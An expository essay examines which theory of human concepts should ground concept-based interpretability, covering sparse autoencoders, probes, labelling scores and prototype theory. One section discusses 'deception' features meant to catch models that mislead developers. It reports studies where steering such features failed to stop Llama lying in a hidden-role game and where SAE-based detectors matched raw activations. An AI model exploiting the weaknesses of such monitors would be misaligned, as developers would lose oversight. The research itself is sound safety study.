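# Which theory of human concepts should ground concept-based interpretability

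## How features are found in a model and why they are called concepts

Concept-based interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains what a neural network does in terms of concepts, such as coffee, stripes or refusal, that researchers claim to find in the network's internal activity. A network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, and people cannot directly interpret the numbers in those layers. Researchers therefore identify a *feature*, a measurable pattern in the activity, and label it with a word. The feature's *activation* is a number that measures how strongly it responds to a given input. Whether the word fits depends partly on the network and partly on what a concept is, and psychologists and philosophers have several rival theories of concepts.

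Two features in Llama 3.1, an open language model made by Meta, show why the choice of theory matters. A second language model read passages that activated them and labeled both as being about coffee. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found that the feature from layer 18 responds to "coffee" and "espresso" in English and to coffee words in German and Japanese. They also used *steering*, which means adding or removing a feature while the model runs. When they turned the feature up, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. The feature from layer 29 is labeled "references to coffee" but responds to the letters "coff" more generally, including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues turned it down and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model used words like "casket"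 instead of "coffin".

The layer 18 feature does not respond to "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema", and the layer 29 feature does respond to coffee, so calling the first label true and the second false requires a rule about what a feature must do to deserve its label. Researchers seldom state that rule.

### How researchers obtain features

The simplest candidates are single neurons. In network dissection, a method that Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe, researchers start with images on which people have outlined the regions that show a concept $C$, say a bird's head. They run each image $x$ through the network, record the region $M(x)$ where one unit's activation exceeds a threshold, and compare it with the outlined region $L_C(x)$:

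$$\mathrm{IoU}(C)=\frac{\sum_x |M(x)\cap L_C(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x)\cup L_C(x)|}$$

The score is 1 if the two regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A unit that scores above a chosen cutoff counts as representing the concept. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity.

Researchers have therefore turned to *directions*, lines in the space of a network's activity along which they measure a feature's strength. One method uses labelled examples. To find a concept activation vector (CAV) for stripes, a researcher feeds the network images with and without stripes, records one layer's activity for each image, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The researcher can then move the activity for a picture of a zebra slightly along that vector and see whether the network's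 probability for "zebra" rises.

A probe is also a classifier trained on a layer's activity, usually with several possible answers, such as noun, verb or adjective. Researchers use it to test whether the layer carries the information at all. Lee and colleagues warn that a probe may find a mere correlation, since it learns separately from the network and may use information the network ignores. For example, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) recount in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a linear probe can read parts of speech from the activity of the language model BERT with more than 97 per cent accuracy, yet removing the information that such probes use barely affected how well BERT predicted words.

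Unlike CAVs and probes, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels, so it can find features that nobody thought to look for. It is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. SAEs are motivated by the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can store more features than its activity has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. If features are seldom active together, the interference between them does little harm.

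An SAE tries to undo this packing. Let $h$ be the model's activity at some point, written as a list of numbers. The encoder computes the activations of the features, and the decoder rebuilds $h$ from them:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{in}}h+b_{\text{in}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{out}}z=\sum_i z_i w_i$$

Here $W_{\text{in}}$, $b_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers the SAE learns, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, typically one that replaces negative values with zero. The activation of feature $i$ is $z_i$, and its direction $w_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{out}}$. The SAEs in the coffee study have eight times as many features as $h$ has dimensions, about 32,000 for each layer. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

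$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total activation, which pushes most of the $z_i$ to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains, designers usually fix the length of every $w_i$ at one. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking all its activations and lengthening all its directions to match, without making the code sparser.

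Training favours a reconstruction that uses few features, without any reference to concepts such as coffee. A person or a language model supplies the concept afterwards, by reading the passages that activate a feature and naming what they seem to share. The procedure also does not guarantee a unique set of features. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) reports that many existing extraction methods do not reliably recover one canonical set, so the same change to a "concept" can translate into different changes to the network.

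### What the field means by "feature"

The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three and were not quite happy with any. A feature might be any function of the input, but then a mixture of cat and car would count as much as cat does. It might be a property that humans understand, but AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, may well rely on chemical structures that nobody yet understands. Or it might be a property that would reliably have its own neuron in any sufficiently large network. They wrote with this last definition in mind, though they conceded that it is slightly circular.

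Later surveys still disagree, partly about where a feature is. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) treats a feature as a property of the input that the model encodes, so "animal" and "has four legs" are features of the word "dog". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) treats it as a direction in the model's own activity. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher, traces both usages through the field's founding papers, sometimes within a single paper. It separates them with a distinction from the study of minds, between the *vehicle*, which is the thing inside the system that represents, and the *content*, which is what it represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. In these terms,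 the layer 29 feature is a vehicle, and the dispute is about its content, which might be coffee or a string of four letters.

The surveys also differ on whether a human has to understand a feature. The 2024 review of language models defines features as human-interpretable. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) instead defines them as the units of a network's representations that cannot be broken down into simpler, distinct factors. Joshi and colleagues use the loosest definition, which counts any subspace of a layer's activity as a feature. It would include both coffee features, but also a direction chosen at random, and it leaves the meaning of each feature to be determined by experiment.

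Barez and colleagues set much stricter requirements. They define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, whether or not humans have a word for it. A feature associated with that concept is a geometric structure in the model's activity whose activation both predicts the concept and is causally relevant to its presence or expression. This excludes random directions. It also excludes probes that read information the model never uses, because they don't meet the causal requirement.

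The layer 29 feature in the coffee case still meets the stricter definition. "Coffee" is much more common than "coffin" in ordinary text, so the feature probably predicts talk of coffee rather well, and turning it down would presumably suppress the word. The definition sets no limit on what else a feature may respond to. More importantly, we can apply it only if we already know which concept we are asking about, so it doesn't explain what distinguishes the concept of coffee from a unit of information about spelling.

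### What a concept is expected to do

A person who has the concept of coffee can sort drinks into coffee and other things, and can infer that an unfamiliar cup of it will probably keep a guest awake. Concepts also combine, so someone who has never met the phrase "coffee tax" understands it at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) reports that many theorists appeal to such combination to explain how people can think an unlimited number of thoughts. People also use concepts to communicate, which works because a listener has roughly the same ones. This last use attracts interpretability researchers, who hope for what *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) calls a common alphabet between users and model. A feature that responds to the right inputs does the sorting, but its activations alone will not show whether it plays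 any part in inference or combination.

How a concept sorts things also doesn't determine its meaning. The *extension* of a concept is the set of things it applies to. A concept's meaning includes how it presents those things, so two concepts can have the same extension but different meanings. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" refer to the same man, but many people don't know that Orwell was Blair. Similarly, animals with hearts and animals with kidneys are nearly the same group, so a feature that detected one group perfectly would detect the other almost perfectly. To tell which group the feature represents, a researcher needs cases where an animal has one organ but not the other. This problem is constant in networks because many properties occur together in their training text. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic. Testing whether a model represents them separately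 requires examples in which one changes and the other stays the same.

For most of the history of philosophy, the standard account of meaning was the classical theory, which holds that a concept is a definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* describes it as the view that every complex concept can be analysed into conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for falling under it. The usual example is *bachelor*, composed of *unmarried* and *man*. The theory is very appealing because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same components explain how people learn a concept (they assemble the parts), how they categorise (they check each part against the item) and what the concept refers to (whatever satisfies all the parts). It lost support for two main reasons. Centuries of effort produced few definitions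 that withstood counterexamples, and even an ordinary word like "game" seems to have none that covers every game and nothing else. Psychologists then found that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others and classify them faster, whereas on the classical theory everything that meets the definition is equally a member.

### Three standards for calling a feature a concept

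Three of the ideas that took the definition's place suggest tests for a feature.

Under the *coherence standard*, a feature is a concept if the inputs that activate it are similar. The standard draws on the prototype and exemplar theories in psychology, which explain categories by similarity to a summary or to remembered members. Whether the layer 29 feature is a concept under this standard depends on which kind of similarity counts, which still has to be specified, since "coffee" and "coffin" are similar in spelling but in little else.

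The *functional-role standard* counts a feature as a concept if it plays the role in the model that the concept plays in thought. A coffee feature, for example, should help the model move from "espresso" to "caffeine", and removing it should damage that step. Ronge and colleagues adopt a working definition of this general kind from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben. It combines a test of activation with a test of manipulation.

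Under the *causal-theory standard*, a feature is a concept if it belongs to a body of knowledge about why the category's properties occur together. For example, coffee is bitter, comes from roasted seeds and keeps people awake, and someone who understands coffee knows something about how these facts are related. The standard comes from the "theory theory" in psychology, which holds that concepts are embedded in small explanatory theories, mostly about causes.

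### Three things "causal" can mean

The word "causal" turns up throughout this literature in three senses, and a feature can satisfy one without the others.

A feature may have effects inside the model, as in the definition by Barez and colleagues, and researchers test for these effects by intervening. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a model refusing a harmful request. Suppose that a layer's activity $h$ predicts whether the model will refuse, $y$, so that $p(y\mid h)\neq p(y)$. This shows only that the layer's activity carries information about refusal. If a researcher overwrites the activity with a chosen value $\tilde h$ and finds that $p(y\mid do(h:=\tilde h))$ differs from the ordinary rate of refusal, then intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. This does not show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for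 a new way of tricking the model. Claiming that a particular change would have made the model refuse a specific prompt it had complied with requires still stronger evidence.

The causal-theory standard concerns the knowledge of causes in the world that a concept may contain. The layer 29 feature clearly affects what Llama writes, but nothing suggests that it contains information about why coffee wakes people up. Williams and colleagues list as an open question whether language models represent causal information about real things or only the grammar and statistics of words. Steering experiments alone cannot answer this, because steering also works with a feature for a bare string of letters.

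The third sense comes from the philosophy of language. A view associated with Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam holds that a word refers to its object through a causal chain from the object, through earlier speakers, to the present one. People with quite false beliefs about gold can therefore still talk about gold. If the same is true of networks, a feature could be about coffee because coffee influenced the human writing in the training text, even if the model's knowledge of coffee were poor. This is one of several proposals about what determines a representation's content. Williams and colleagues mention others, in which content depends on a feature's effects on behaviour, its relations to other representations, or a structural correspondence between the network's activity and the world.

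### What depends on the answer

Mislabelling a coffee feature does little harm, but mislabelling a "deception" feature could do more, because developers hope to use such features to catch a model that misleads them. Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing another to hold a false belief, and lying as asserting something one does not believe. Williams and colleagues stress that these definitions exclude a lot, including false statements made in jokes, fiction, role play and plain error. It is also controversial whether language models have beliefs or intentions.

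The three standards would accept different features under this label. A feature that responded whenever a text described somebody lying would be coherent, but it would also activate while the model honestly summarised a crime novel. The functional-role standard requires the feature to be active when the model itself misleads someone, and to affect whether it does so. The causal-theory standard also requires the feature to connect with knowledge of why agents deceive, what they want and what they expect others to believe.

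Experiments with SAE features give some encouragement but more reason for caution. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found a few features that switched almost completely between prompts instructing a model to be truthful and prompts instructing it to deceive. However, the paper selected the features that differed most between the two conditions, and a feature that responds to an instruction to deceive may not respond to deception without one. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested something closer to uninstructed deception by having Llama 3.3 70B play a game of hidden roles and adjusting the SAE features whose automatic labels mentioned deception. Turning these features fully down or fully up did not stop the model from claiming to be a Snail when its assigned role was Slugmaster. Either the labels were wrong or the SAE had missed whatever produces the lie,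 and the experiment did not distinguish between these explanations.

Detection is a more modest aim than control, and for this SAE features seem to work about as well as the raw activity that they break into nameable parts. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared the two for detecting deception in Google's Gemma-2-27B, using a single layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Detectors built on SAE features mostly scored the same as those built on raw activity or slightly lower, with some gains in a setting that put the model under pressure over harmful content.

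A developer who wants to detect only the kinds of lie already tested needs a good correlation but no theory of concepts. Joshi and colleagues call this instrumental adequacy and contrast it with faithfulness to what the model represents. But developers mostly want to catch lies they have not thought of, told in situations they did not test, so they rely on the feature extending to new cases as the concept does.

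## Judging a feature by how alike its examples are

Interpretability researchers seldom name the coherence standard, but most of their methods apply it. In their review, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) loosely relate human concepts to groupings of similar examples. Researchers have turned this idea into several procedures, which differ mainly in where the similarity judgments come from. The source may be the people who annotated a set of images, the network under study, a language model, or a second network trained for another purpose.

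### Overlap with labelled regions

In network dissection, the parts of different images that activate a unit count as alike if annotators gave them the same label. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used images annotated with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Each unit's threshold was set so that its activation exceeded it at only 0.5 per cent of image locations. The unit was then matched to the concept whose annotated regions best overlapped the regions above the threshold, measured by intersection over union (IoU). It counted as a detector for that concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04.

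A threshold of 0.04 is low. If the unit's region and the labelled region are equally large, a score of 0.04 means that less than 8 per cent of each region overlaps the other. Even the example units that Bau and colleagues display on the project's website, with labels such as "dog", "train" and "airplane", score only about 0.09 to 0.29.

Bau and colleagues also paid raters to check the labels. For each unit, the raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted and judged whether a label described most of them. For the top convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise places, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of labels written by people. For the lowest layer, they accepted 82 per cent of the human labels but only 37 per cent of the automatic ones, because the annotations contained too few words for simple colours and textures.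 Both comparisons cover only units that people had already found interpretable.

Another experiment suggests that the test measures something specific to the original units. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the 256 units of one layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotation preserved all the information in the layer, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent.

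A fixed vocabulary still limits what the method can find. Räz (2023) points out in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that the best match on a list may be wrong if the list lacks the right concept.

### Clusters and intruders

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) did without the list in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. They explicitly required coherence, meaning that examples of a concept should look similar to each other and different from examples of other concepts. Their method, ACE, starts with about 50 images of one class, such as police vans. It divides each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It runs every segment through the network under study, groups segments that produce similar activity in a late layer, and discards those far from the centre of their group. A resulting cluster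 might contain tyres or police logos. A separate step uses concept activation vectors to estimate how much each cluster matters to the network's prediction, since a coherent cluster may be irrelevant to it.

ACE groups segments by the network's own activity, so Ghorbani and colleagues needed an independent check. They showed 30 people sets of six images and asked which one was conceptually different. Participants found the intruder in 99 per cent of the questions about ACE's clusters and 97 per cent of those about hand-labelled concepts. In another task, participants described clusters in one word. On average, only 56 per cent used the most common word or a synonym of it. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". People agreed almost perfectly that the segments belonged together, but much less on what they were examples of.

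Intruder tests are harder with features from language models. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on SmolLM2, a small language model, and took the test themselves. Each question had five short passages. Four activated the feature, and the fifth, the intruder, activated only other features. Across 56 features, they found the intruder 65 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. They scored above 80 per cent on a third of the features and below 30 per cent on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores on the same test correlated with theirs at 0.84, so a language model can reasonably replace human raters when there are thousands of features to judge.

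A feature can also pass because its examples share something trivial. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied an intruder test to features from a model that predicts protein structure. A language model found the intruder in 34.3 per cent of 5,640 trials. A simple rule that compared only which residues (the building blocks of the protein chain) each example highlighted found it in 36.3 per cent. Of the 17 features that passed with the language model as judge, 16 also passed with the rule. These features are coherent, but perhaps only in a trivial way, like a feature for the letters "coff".

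### Labels written by a language model

Automated labelling adds a description in words. The method became well known in 2023 through OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. A language model reads passages that strongly activate a neuron and writes a label for it. A model then uses only the label to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to each word of other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an earlier model. About one in 300 scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly.

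*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether each neuron activated on all and only the text its label described. It found high error rates even among the labels with the highest GPT-4 scores.

Predicting a number for every word is expensive, so researchers have developed simpler tasks. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare OpenAI's score, known as simulation, with three others:

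- **Detection:** a language model reads the label and decides which whole passages activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing:** the model sees passages with some words marked and decides whether the marks are in the right place. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with a label about positions in American football. Marking "tight end" is correct, but marking "about" and "men" in a sentence about offensive line coaches is not.
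- **Purity:** the model grades how well passages fit the label, and the score is high if the best-fitting passages are also those with the strongest activations.

People and language models give similar answers on such tasks. For *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the labelling and prediction for 30 SAE features from Google's Gemma-2-2B, and each made 450 predictions. Their answers matched those of GPT-5-mini 97.3 per cent of the time, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.74. The correlation is probably more informative, because two judges can agree very often by both answering "no" to most passages.

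The scores are much less stable than this agreement suggests. Van der Ben and colleagues scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time, and calculated the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. A share of 1 means that each feature always gets the same score, and a share near 0 means that the differences are mostly noise. When they drew a new random sample of passages from the same collection of text, the share was at most 0.18 for detection and around zero for simulation and purity. The ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Simulation and detection scores were much more stable when only the labels were reworded, with shares between 0.82 and 0.93. The average score over many features also stayed fairly steady, so the problem is easy to miss when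 looking only at averages. A single run isn't enough to determine whether a particular feature meets the coherence standard.

### The monosemanticity score

A feature is monosemantic if it responds to only one concept. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, turn this into a measure of similarity that needs neither labels nor a human judge. They run a large set of images through the model and rescale the feature's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the rescaled activation for image $n$ $\tilde a_n$. A second network, the encoder, converts each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it. The similarity $s_{nm}$ of two images is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The score is the average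 similarity over all pairs of different images, weighted by how strongly both activate the feature:

$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m}$$

Dividing by the total weight follows the version in Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*

Suppose that a feature has rescaled activations of 1 for a coffee cup, 0.8 for a coffee pot, 0.5 for a teacup and 0 for a bicycle. Pairs that include the bicycle have zero weight, which leaves three (all numbers are invented):

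| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and pot | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Cup and teacup | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Pot and teacup | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Total | 1.7 | | 1.31 |

The score is 1.31/1.7, or about 0.77. The formula counts every pair twice, but the doubling cancels. Suppose another feature has an activation of 0.5 for the bicycle and 0 for the teacup. If the bicycle's similarity to both the cup and the pot is 0.1, this feature's score is lower, at (0.72 + 0.05 + 0.04)/1.7, or about 0.48.

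Pach and colleagues tested the score against human judgement with 1,000 pairs of features. For each pair, three raters from a pool of 71 saw the 16 images that most strongly activated each feature and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority chose the feature with the higher score 79 per cent of the time. When the two scores differed by less than 0.1, agreement was about 56 per cent, barely better than chance, but it rose above 90 per cent for the largest differences. This is good evidence that the score measures how similar the strongest examples look to people. But the raters were asked about similarity, so their answers can't show that similarity is what makes a feature a concept.

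A low score is also ambiguous, and doesn't always count against a feature. The cup, pot and bicycle feature might mix two unrelated things, or it might represent a broader concept, such as manufactured objects. Or its images might share a word but not an appearance, as swimming pools and billiard tables share "pool". Grandien and colleagues use a low score as a sign of abstraction, and expect a feature for tennis to score lower than one for tennis rackets.

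### Which similarities count

The worked example depends on the assumption that a coffee cup resembles a coffee pot more than a bicycle. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that similarity alone can't justify this. If belonging to any set of things counts as a property, then in a world of $n$ things, every pair shares exactly $2^{n-2}$ properties. With the four images above, the cup and the pot are both in four of the possible sets, and so are the cup and the bicycle. Some pairs become more alike than others only when somebody decides that certain properties matter more.

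The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin made a similar point in 1985 by comparing plums with lawnmowers. Both can be dropped, neither can hear well, and both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, less than 10,001 kilograms and so on, so the list of properties they share is endless. Defining a category as a group of similar things therefore leaves open which similarities count. Murphy and Medin proposed that people's theories about the world determine this, and the causal-theory standard is based on that idea.

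In the monosemanticity score, this choice depends on the encoder. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports the average similarity between images under three encoders. It was 0.52 for CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, 0.33 for BLIP2, another model of images and text, and 0.07 for DINOv3, which learned from images alone. Feature scores followed the same order. In the worked example, if an encoder gave the bicycle a similarity of 0.5 to both the cup and the pot, the second feature's score would rise from 0.48 to 0.69 without any change in the feature.

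Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no outside encoder. It is based on the psychologist Amos Tversky's account of similarity, in which two things are more alike the more properties they share and the fewer that belong to only one of them. Here the properties of an image are the SAE features active on it, and the similarity of two images is the number of features active on both, divided by the number active on at least one. The score therefore relies on the SAE's own features to measure how alike images are, although the test was meant to establish whether those features are concepts. It also favours features that regularly occur with the same others, as wings do with beaks and feathers. A feature for red, which appears on apples, buses and dresses, would probably score poorly however accurately it tracked the colour.

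Defenders of similarity can reply that nobody compares things on all their properties. People notice an object's shape and colour, but not whether it weighs less than 10,001 kilograms. The philosopher W. V. Quine held that people are born with a sense of which similarities count, and could never learn from experience without it. An encoder trained on photographs might capture much of this sense. If so, people should largely agree with one another about which examples belong together, and different encoders should agree with people.

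For images, the evidence mostly supports this reply. Ghorbani's participants almost always found the same intruder, and Pach and colleagues found that scores from two encoders, DINOv2 and CLIP, predicted their raters' choices about equally well. But the two encoders gave very different absolute scores. The original neurons of the model under study averaged 0.01 with DINOv2 and 0.48 with CLIP, while one set of SAE features from the model's last layer averaged 0.19 and 0.61. A fixed encoder can therefore help rank features by coherence, but a cutoff for counting as a concept, such as 0.5, would mean little without a reason to prefer one encoder.

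The reply is weaker for language. Paulo and Belrose also scored features by how similar the embeddings of whole passages were. These scores correlated with human performance on the intruder task at only 0.48, compared with 0.84 for Claude. They suspect that the small embedding model captured the general context of a passage but gave too little weight to the words that activated the feature. Two passages can share a topic but not the relevant word, or the word but not the topic, so even a fixed measure of similarity can track the wrong property.

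The similarities people see can also differ from the ones the network uses. Räz gives the example of an image region that people see as a plane but that a network may treat as "a shiny tube with horizontal bars". Human agreement about the images can't rule this out, because the same images fit both descriptions, much as the animals that have hearts also have kidneys.

More coherent SAEs seem to concentrate information about an object in fewer features. Filus and Pokuciński trained classifiers to recognise objects from SAE activations, then removed the single feature most relevant to an object. Accuracy fell more for SAEs with higher average coherence, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88 depending on the model and the score. As with other probes, this doesn't show that the original model relies on those features.

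### What the strongest examples leave out

Many coherence tests show the judge only the inputs that activate a feature most strongly. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use six images to explain why this is a problem: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Suppose a feature activates only on the dogs and the cat, so its correct label is "pet".

| Label | Share of activating images that fit the label | Share of images fitting the label that activate the feature | Overlap (IoU) |
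|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A rater who sees only the images that activate a pet feature will accept the label "animal" as readily as "pet". The rater can catch the mistake only by also seeing images of animals that don't activate the feature.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks for any score that compares a feature with a label. They randomly removed half of the marks that show where a concept is present, or added extra ones, and tested whether the score fell as it should. Only 5 of 18 measures, including ordinary correlation and IoU, passed both checks. AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen example of the concept ranks above a randomly chosen non-example, failed. So did scores computed only from top-activating and random inputs. Detection, the most stable of the four automated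 scores in van der Ben's experiments, uses both AUC and this kind of sampling. So a stable score may still be high for a label that is too broad or too narrow.

Judging a label on all inputs is expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that having three people check one label for one neuron against every image in their dataset would cost about $600. They cut the estimated cost of their whole study from $108,000 to $720 by choosing the most informative images and combining the ratings statistically. Ratings need to be combined carefully because raters were wrong about 13 per cent of the time, and at that rate they can report a rare concept by mistake more often than it actually appears.

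Weak activations may also mean something different from strong ones. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divide a neuron's activations into several ranges and find a separate label for each. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that blocking the weaker ranges changed a network's predictions about as much as blocking the strongest activations, so a researcher who ignores all weak activations may miss much of what the neuron contributes. However, some ranges received only generic labels such as "Sky OR Blue", which many neurons shared, so not every weak activation points to a specific concept.

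The monosemanticity score includes weak activations but gives them little weight. A pair of images with rescaled activations of 0.1 each has a weight of 0.01, compared with 1 for a pair at the maximum. The human study behind the score used only each feature's top 16 images, so it provides no evidence about the rest.

Paulo and Belrose tested the whole range by dividing each feature's activations into ten equal groups, from weakest to strongest. Intruders were harder to find among weakly activating passages, but raters still did better than chance. They then gave Llama 3.1 70B five passages that activated the same feature, four from the strongest group and one from the weakest. It picked out the weak one 51 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by guessing. If most features were either on or off for a single concept, strong and weak examples should have been nearly impossible to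 tell apart.

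## Prototype theory: whether a feature responds most to typical members

If weak activations differ in kind from strong ones, activation strength might measure what psychologists call *typicality*, or how good an example of its category an input is. A bird feature would then respond more to a robin than to a penguin. Typicality is the main evidence for prototype theory, which holds that people represent a category by a summary of what its members are typically like. The theory suggests a stricter version of the coherence standard, under which a feature's inputs should resemble one another and the more typical ones should activate it more strongly.

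### Typicality and family resemblance

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how well items fitted their idea or image of a category. They found this easy and largely agreed on the ratings. When 200 American students rated 60 items as examples of furniture, chair and sofa ranked first, lamp about halfway down, and telephone last.

Typicality affects how fast people classify an item, and it also predicts where they become unsure. In *Natural categories* (1978), Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked 30 students in two separate sessions whether items belonged to categories, using 540 item-category pairs. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't. They disagreed about items of middling typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers about them between sessions. Hampton's explanation in *Concepts as Prototypes* is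 that people compare an item with the prototype and include it if the match passes a threshold, so small random changes in the comparison affect the answer only for items near that threshold.

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tried to explain why some members of a category are more typical than others. They took their hypothesis from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that the things a word applies to need not all have something in common. These things may be related like the letter pairs AB, BC, CD and DE, where each pair shares a letter with the next but no letter appears in all four. Rosch and Mervis proposed that the most typical members of a category share the most properties with its other members and the fewest with members of other categories.

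They tested the first half of this with 20 items from each of six categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. Each of 400 students listed the attributes of six items, with a minute and a half for each, so 20 students described each item. Two judges then removed attributes that were plainly false and added any that were plainly true of an item but that students had listed only for other items. An attribute's weight was the number of items in the category that had it, from 1 to 20. An item's family-resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' weights.

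Rosch and Mervis compared these scores with earlier typicality ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Yet no category had more than one attribute that all 20 items shared. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had 2. People may feel sure that all vehicles share something because the first examples they think of have many attributes in common.

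For the second half, Rosch and Mervis used pictures of 15 chairs and 15 cars. The more attributes a chair shared with sofas, stools or cushions, the less typical people found it, with a correlation of −0.67. For cars compared with trucks, buses and motorcycles, the correlation was −0.86. So typicality depends on neighbouring categories as well as a category's own members, which matters for comparing people with linear features.

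### From a prototype to a linear probe

The simplest mathematical version of the theory treats each item as a point $x$, whose coordinates are the item's properties, and each prototype as the average of its category's members. Suppose that categories A and B have averages $a$ and $b$, and that $d_A=\lVert x-a\rVert$ and $d_B=\lVert x-b\rVert$ are the item's distances from them. Similarity falls as distance grows, for instance as $e^{-c\,d^2}$, where the positive number $c$ sets how fast. The probability that a person puts the item in A is its similarity to A as a share of its total similarity to both:

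$$P(A\mid x)=\frac{e^{-c\,d_A^2}}{e^{-c\,d_A^2}+e^{-c\,d_B^2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(d_B^2-d_A^2)}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two squared distances. Expanding them gives

$$\begin{aligned}d_B^2-d_A^2&=(\lVert x\rVert^2-2\,b\cdot x+\lVert b\rVert^2)-(\lVert x\rVert^2-2\,a\cdot x+\lVert a\rVert^2)\\&=2(a-b)\cdot x+\lVert b\rVert^2-\lVert a\rVert^2\end{aligned}$$

The term $\lVert x\rVert^2$ cancels, leaving a weighted sum of the item's coordinates plus a constant, which is what a linear probe computes. In the probe's standard form, $P=1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)})$, the weights are $w=2c(a-b)$ and the constant is $\beta=c(\lVert b\rVert^2-\lVert a\rVert^2)$.

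Conversely, we can write any linear probe as a comparison with two points. We place the points directly opposite each other, at equal distances on either side of the probe's boundary, and choose $c$ to match the probe's steepness. But infinitely many pairs work, and neither point has to be the average of a real category, so a probe having this form doesn't show that the network stores prototypes. The same applies to an SAE feature, whose activation also starts from a weighted sum.

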